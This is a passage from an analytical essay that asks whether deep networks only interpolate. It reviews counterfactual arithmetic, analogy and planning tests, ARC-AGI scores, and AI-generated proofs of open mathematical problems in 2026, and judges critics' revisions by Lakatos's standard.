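These scores are out of date. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives examples of reasoning models adding 66 and 50 in base 7. In some examples, the model carries directly in base 7. In others, it converts the numbers to base 10, adds 48 + 35 = 83, and converts the result back to 146. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares bases 7 and 10 using 32 attempts at each problem, which distinguishes sums that a model occasionally gets wrong from sums that it never gets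 right.

*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that models calculate better when numbers appear in scripts and formats that are common in their training data, even though the rules of arithmetic stay the same.

### Alphabets in a new order

The dispute over letter-string problems began when GPT-3 did well on them. If *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* become? Most people answer *i j k m*. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these problems.

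The alphabet is one of the most common sequences in text, so GPT-3 might have relied on having seen it so often. Damian Hodel and Jevin West's *Response* (2023) and Lewis and Mitchell's *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) tested this by changing the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell extended their study in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with a list of symbols, and printed the new alphabet in each prompt. They gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models.

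On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse when the alphabet changed, and worst with symbols.

People were less robust on harder problems, such as those where the second string ran backwards or contained irrelevant letters. With one such complication, their average fell to 35.8%, compared with 27.1% for GPT-4, and they did much worse with symbols than with letters. With three complications, people got 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%. So the contrast between people and models is clear only on problems people find easy.

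Lewis and Mitchell also tested grids of digits in which the solver has to fill in a missing cell. The missing cell is normally at the bottom right. They moved it to a random position in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another:

| Solver | Original grids | Missing cell moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
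| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

The unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference, but moving the gap lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a test grid. One possible reason for the drop is that language models learn by continuing text. When the gap comes last, the answer is the next item, but when it comes earlier, the model has to use rows that follow it. If so, the models depended more on the form of the task than on its content. The symbol result contradicts the prediction that models fail on anything that looks new.

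Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models' real weakness was counting. Their shuffled alphabet contains the run *k w b f z t* and, a few letters later, the run *q a h v g m*. To find the rule that turns *q a h v* into *q a h m*, the solver has to notice that *v* is in position 15, counting from 0, and *m* in position 17. The same jump of two from *f*, in position 6, turns *k w b f* into *k w b t*.

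A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people, and much better than GPT-4 without code. It used code only to look up the letters' positions, and nobody had told it to. The reported error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one letter and 30 of 60 with a step of two. People also did worse when the step was two. On nine of the ten problems that extended a sequence by a step of two, GPT-4 did not use code to measure the step and got the answer wrong.

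This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve the analogies once it had the letters' positions. When letters are replaced by their positions, a shuffled alphabet is as orderly as the usual one, much as swapping the codes made odd numbers easy for a network trained on even ones. But the result doesn't isolate counting as the cause, because Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually explained its reasoning at length. Some of the gain may come from that reasoning. Trouble with counting also doesn't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found, because their models were generally good at naming the next letter in a changed alphabet.

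Contamination is an unlikely explanation of the success. Webb and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new alphabet and got nearly the same result.

Later comparisons with people have had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that children and adults easily transferred their skill to unfamiliar domains, while the models it tested did not. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that in a different set of analogy problems by Musker and colleagues, Claude 3 matched people on one task while GPT-4 and Llama-405B fell short.

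These results don't show how reasoning models would do. Lewis and Mitchell left those models to later work, and the journal version of their study has a narrower title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025). The letter-string gap is therefore a finding about older models answering without tools.

### Planning with disguised names

In Blocksworld, a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues disguise the task by renaming everything in it without changing the rules. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces their version, in which picking up a block becomes "Attack", putting it down becomes "Succumb", and holding it becomes "Pain".

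This is a cleaner test than base 9 because the changed version is formally just as hard as the original. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's set of planning tests, notes that the two versions are identical for a standard planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. But the words "Attack" and "Pain" can also mislead a language model, so the benchmark includes a version that uses random strings of letters and digits. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses neutral labels such as "act3" and "pred7".

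GPT-3 and similar models almost never solved Blocksworld planning problems when the names were disguised. When *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) asked for the shortest plan, the best result was 8 out of 600. The paper concluded that models might rely on the meanings of the words. But these models also planned poorly with the ordinary names, so their scores had little room to fall.

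The first reasoning model improved on both versions of the task, but the gap between them widened. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% with misleading names and 37.3% with random names. Earlier models had solved a few percent at most with misleading names and none with random ones. The 60-point gap between ordinary and random names favours the critic, but the rise from zero to more than a third with random names does not.

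Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) built a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since extended it to 2026 models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and replaced every name with a random string. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked each plan.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Loss |
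|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a standard planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems and still came within three of the standard planner, which had won a track of the 2023 planning competition. On Blocksworld alone, Gemini 3 Pro solved slightly more problems with random names (39 of 45) than with ordinary ones (35). But GPT-5 fell from 21 with ordinary names to 12 with random ones, so whether random names still lower scores depends on the model.

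Recognising the disguised problems doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its written reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure, but never the remaining four. If its success depended on recognition, it should have lost far more problems in the four domains it never identified. It lost 7 of 141 problems in those domains and 7 of 104 in the four it often identified.

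Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems, sometimes up to the limit. A person working with unfamiliar labels would probably also need more time.

The original disguises may now be too familiar to be a useful test. PlanBench has been public since 2022, so newer models could have trained on problems in which "Attack" means picking up a block. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested newer models on four PlanBench tasks, two of them disguised. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% on average, with little difference among the tasks. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% and varied much more across tasks. Corrêa and colleagues' problems are better evidence because nobody had published them before the test.

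Researchers can still produce a large gap by choosing the names that harm performance most. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) tested several reasoning models this way, including Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b, and reports steep losses, especially in Blocksworld. OpenAI's o4-mini could translate the new names back when asked, so the renaming had not hidden the structure from it. But names chosen to do the most harm will produce a larger gap than random names, so we can infer little from its size about unfamiliar names in general.

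### New numbers in old word problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made a smaller change. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school math problems from GSM8K, a public collection, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models cannot reason logically. Marcus thinks this paper shows "basically" what he found in 1998.

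However, this test leaves the rules unchanged. A word problem with 14 apples instead of 12 is about as close to familiar problems as a new one can be, so Chollet's local generalisation should cover it easily. A model that solves the original but fails on this version has probably memorised the original, and so does worse than the interpolation claim predicts. A real drop in accuracy would therefore point more to contamination than to networks merely interpolating.

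It is also unclear how often the drop is real. A model that solves 80% of problems in general could easily score 72% or 88% on a particular set of 100. The 5,000 new versions are not 5,000 independent results either, because 50 versions of a hard problem are all hard. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, therefore reanalysed the test with a model that gives each original problem its own difficulty. If *p* is the chance of a right answer, then

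log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + β*v* + γ*n*,

where *b* is the starting level for that problem, *v* is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original, and *n* measures how large the numbers in the text are. The effect of rewording is β, and the effect of larger numbers is γ.

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple researchers had written that the range did not increase significantly. Once Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight. They also reworded the worked examples in the prompt in four ways, and five of the eight models showed no significant drop with any of the rewordings. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation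 for the drop than patterns learned from the training data.

A drop that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and 100 original problems are too few to detect a small one. Many models dropped together, but this adds little evidence because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier, every model would do worse on the new versions. The reanalysis therefore weakens the original conclusion without proving that the models reason well.

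It also doesn't cover newer models. All 20 models come from the original study and have fewer than 30 billion weights, so the gap shrank because of better statistics, not better models.

### How large a gap does the claim predict?

The strictest version of the interpolation claim, that models have only memorised how to do the usual task, predicts that their accuracy will fall to the level of guessing when the rule changes. GPT-4's 53.6% on chess openings fits this prediction, since half the openings were legal and guessing would get 50%. Its 38.6% on two-digit addition in base 9 does not, because guessing the sum almost never works. Doing far better than chance on a changed rule counts against pure recitation, even when accuracy drops a lot from the usual task.

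A weaker version predicts only that models will do worse, by any amount, when a rule changes. A model that did equally well under both rules would refute it, but it does not distinguish networks from people, who would usually do worse too. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse in a limited time but could manage the new rule if they had long enough, though they did not test anyone.

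A more useful version of the claim predicts that models will lose more than people on the same changes. On Lewis and Mitchell's grids, GPT-4 lost 33 points when the missing cell moved and people lost none, which supports the prediction. When symbols replaced digits, GPT-4 lost 1.8 points and people lost 1.1, which does not support it. The comparison needs changes that people find easy, and enough original problems to measure a small difference.

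One version of the claim is that better models improve only by covering more of the familiar tasks. If so, their planning scores should rise much faster with ordinary names than with random names. Instead, from DeepSeek-R1 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number of problems solved rose by 88 with ordinary names and by 138 with random ones.

A critic could answer that the companies trained the newer models on other disguised puzzles. New problems with random names rule out copying but not that kind of practice, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. As with Lake and Baroni's transformer, the claim would then be only that models fail on kinds of change they have not practised.

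## Do solved puzzles and new mathematical results refute the claim?

Solved puzzles and new mathematical results refute the strictest version of the claim, that a network can solve only problems close to ones it has seen solved. Looser versions survive if combining known ideas in a new way counts as interpolation, and critics have been inconsistent about whether it does.

ARC-AGI-3 is the third generation of a test that Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, designed to measure what interpolation cannot supply. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory.

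### A new rule in every puzzle

Chollet introduced the first generation, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it has not seen before. A high score on a familiar task is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough training data can produce one.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid without a partner. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the test grid. Suppose the first grid of every pair shows green outlines. In the second grid, the area inside each closed outline is yellow, while outlines with a gap are unchanged. The test grid has larger outlines, one of which has a gap in a corner. The right answer colours the inside of every outline yellow except that one.

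Courtois and colleagues trained a network at length on one rule, filling shapes, and it still failed on complicated shapes. An ARC solver gets about three examples per puzzle, and the next puzzle may have a very different rule, such as "keep only the largest shape". As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, Chollet made the puzzles by hand, kept some hidden, and avoided anything that depends on language or schooling.

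Chollet thinks networks rely on closeness to training examples. Such closeness is little help with ARC puzzles, because the right answer for a given test grid depends on the demonstrations. Solved puzzles also do not cover the hidden ones if each puzzle has its own rule. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) describes ARC as a test of "broad" generalisation, a level above the local kind that Chollet accepts networks have.

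He thought some machines could succeed and recommended program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the demonstrations, then runs it on the test grid. A program that fills closed outlines, for example, works on outlines of any size.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Chollet's expectation held for language models for about four years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 close to 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Brute-force searches through possible programs had scored up to 50% years earlier.

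In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles, so o3 knew the format even though the test puzzles were new to it. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Even with 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which people find straightforward.

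ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, with puzzles that are harder for machines. Chollet thought o3 might score below 30% on it, while a smart person would score over 95%. In February 2026, Google reported that its model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%.

ARC-AGI-3 has no demonstrations. The player gets a turn-based game without instructions and has to find out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

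Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and its moves back. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize ran both with six settings for how much the model reasons:

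| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

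The choice of harness matters more for ranking companies than for the interpolation claim, because neither harness tells the model the rules of a game. The standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes, and people would also do worse if they forgot everything except their notes between moves.

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had thought that a model might finish a game but would need much more trial and error than a person, and now says it was wrong.

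ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. A critic can add that OpenAI may have trained Astra on the public games or similar ones, which outsiders cannot rule out.

### Had Chollet allowed for this?

In the 2024 post, Chollet compares a language model to a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves the matching program, and the model runs it on the input. Such a model can become very skilled at familiar tasks, but it cannot assemble a new program for an unfamiliar task. He thinks o3 can do this by searching at test time through many possible chains of reasoning, each a program in ordinary language, while another model rates how promising they are.

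He had largely allowed for a success of this kind. The 2019 paper already discussed program synthesis, and before o3 he had called program search guided by deep learning the best path to general intelligence. But he lists two ways o3 differs from what he had in mind. Its programs are sentences that a computer cannot execute and check against the puzzle, and it depends on examples of reasoning written by human experts. He had predicted that search would help, but not that searching through plain text would be enough.

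The explanation is weak because Chollet was guessing at how o3 works, as he says himself. If o3 is a single network that writes a long text before it answers, then a deep network did the adapting. "Deep networks merely interpolate" would then have to become a claim about one pass through a network, which in a language model produces one word or part of a word. That claim is much narrower than what most people take the slogan to mean.

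With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, which suggests that it did not need a long search before each move. This was far more than one pass, however, because Astra played over many turns and saw the result of each move.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Another of its scripts compared its predictions with what happened in the game. Chollet had found that o3 lacked executable programs like these, checked against the world. PRO-LONG is therefore closer to what he recommended, although a language model wrote the programs.

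### Problems that nobody had solved

A puzzle designer always knows the answer, so a critic can suspect that something similar was in the training data. An open mathematical problem has no known solution to leak, but someone has to check that it really is open. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that a website of Erdős problems had missed.

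Thomas Bloom, who runs that website, later chose the problems for a more careful test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes 68 problems that he considered important and difficult, about a tenth of those still unsolved in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove the statement.

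Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. In extra attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck does not explain those successes. It failed two to five times each on most of the remaining problems.

The failures are hard to interpret because the model had to both find a proof and write it in Lean. Mathematicians can cite a deep theorem in a sentence, but a Lean proof may have to prove that theorem from scratch. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

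According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or models had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. Training data for the models Epoch AI tested ended in June 2026 at the latest, before any of the solutions existed, so contamination with the answers cannot explain results on these problems.

### What outsiders have checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the company published manuscripts on roughly one in eleven.

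OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification and has since corrected 14 more papers, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

If a proof passes Lean's check, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. The results that OpenAI has announced since September show how much can be left open:

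- **Fluid flow.** In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean version is probably a correct solution anyway.
- **Particle physics.** Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's model proved that it is mathematically consistent. Five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matches the problem. OpenAI had convened the committee, whose members "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports.
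- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI claims to have disproved this widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, confirms that the Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound, but does not judge the proof.
- **Hard-to-compute formulas.** On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined formulas have no efficient method of calculation. Anthropic's passed three independent proof-checking programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full review by mathematicians.

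Even so, Astra's solutions in Epoch AI's own runs are better evidence about interpolation than these famous results, because outsiders chose the problems, fixed the formal statements in advance, set the budget and ran the checker.

### Do new proofs only recombine old ideas?

Defenders of the interpolation claim can accept all of this and answer that the models only recombine techniques from the literature. That is a fair description of some results. According to Scientific American, the key step in one of Astra's proofs combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Scientific American also reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban devised in the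 1980s.

Other results fit the description less well. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. The October manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to compute. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and calls it "alien craziness". Lean had certified the proof, but apparently nobody yet understood it, so her judgement of its novelty was a first impression.

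The reply faces a harder problem because in one sense no proof could contradict it. Every proof that Lean accepts, whether by a person or a machine, applies a fixed set of logical rules in sequence, so at that level all mathematics is recombination. The defender therefore has to say how large the recombined parts are. If the parts are whole techniques, choosing and ordering them can still be most of the difficulty. With 1,000 techniques to choose from at each step, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible sequences of ten steps, and nearly all of them prove nothing of interest.

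The reply also conflicts with critics' earlier predictions. Critics from Fodor and Pylyshyn onwards have counted failures to recombine known parts against networks. Chollet, too, treats recombination at test time as the ability that language models lacked and o3 gained. A critic who counts failures to recombine as evidence that networks only interpolate cannot also count successful recombination as interpolation.

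Opponents make the simpler objection that the reply also applies to most human discovery. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by adapting existing techniques and building on a link that other mathematicians had found between the theorem and a conjecture about elliptic curves. Nobody says that he merely interpolated. After the October release, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, The Straits Times, 2026). A defender may accept that people interpolate too, but then the slogan no longer describes a weakness of networks.

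The reply would be testable if the defender specified the parts in advance. For the result that combined ideas from 2016 and 2019, someone could train a model only on mathematics written before 2016 and give it the same problem. If models can only recombine published techniques, this model should fail, while one of the same size trained on the literature up to 2020 should sometimes succeed. If the model trained on pre-2016 mathematics also succeeded, it would have had to find the missing ideas itself.

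### Revisions that predict and revisions that only absorb

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose standard for revising theories came up with Neptune and Vulcan, also described what people do when a counterexample threatens a favourite claim. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, open with a line from his *Proofs and Refutations*, in which a class discusses a formula for solids with flat faces:

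corners − edges + faces = 2.

Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube fits, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, a pupil rescues the formula by deciding that the hollow cube is not a proper solid, a move Lakatos called monster-barring. Stretching "interpolation" to cover each new proof similarly saves the slogan that deep networks merely interpolate.

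But not every revision is an excuse. Lakatos called a revision progressive if some of its new predictions succeed, and degenerating if it only explains away failures.

Chollet's revision of 2024 is partly progressive. He attributed the limit to models that do not recombine knowledge at test time, and so predicted that more computing power would not have brought GPT-4 to o3's results and that ARC-AGI-2 would be much harder for o3. ARC Prize's expectation about trial and error was also testable, and it turned out to be wrong. Saying after each success that the model must have trained on something similar is degenerating, unless the critic also names a kind of puzzle that the same model will fail.

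The other camp can also make excuses. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 and blamed the harness. This could have been an excuse, but it implied that the score would rise if the model kept its reasoning between steps. The score tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also showed a large effect. The revision was therefore progressive by Lakatos's standard.

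DeMillo and Lipton argue that proofs become knowledge only when mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed them, and that OpenAI's release hinders this. Their objection would hold even if every proof were correct and original, so it doesn't support the claim that networks only interpolate.

LeCun rejects that claim but has since argued that language models have other limits. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots now answer that question correctly. In 2023 he argued that models which write one word at a time will inevitably make mistakes in long answers, because each word adds a small chance of error.

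This is the reasoning behind Dziri and colleagues' formula, and it holds only if a model never recovers from a mistake. The Lean version of the Yang–Mills proof has about a million lines. If the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each line and never corrected any, the chance that every line was right would be about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. The model must have corrected its errors, presumably using Lean's error reports. LeCun could answer that a language model with a proof checker is more than a language model, much as Chollet says that o3 is more than its predecessors. That answer would be progressive only if it came with its own prediction, for example that accuracy without a checker falls at the rate the formula gives.

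The second part of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. For the first part, the model had Balaban's work to draw on. The physicist Edward Witten believes that nothing comparable exists for the mass gap, and he guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". Critics who think that models only recombine known techniques could predict now that no model will prove it until people have supplied the missing ones. A model's proof by a method that experts cannot trace to the literature would then count against them.
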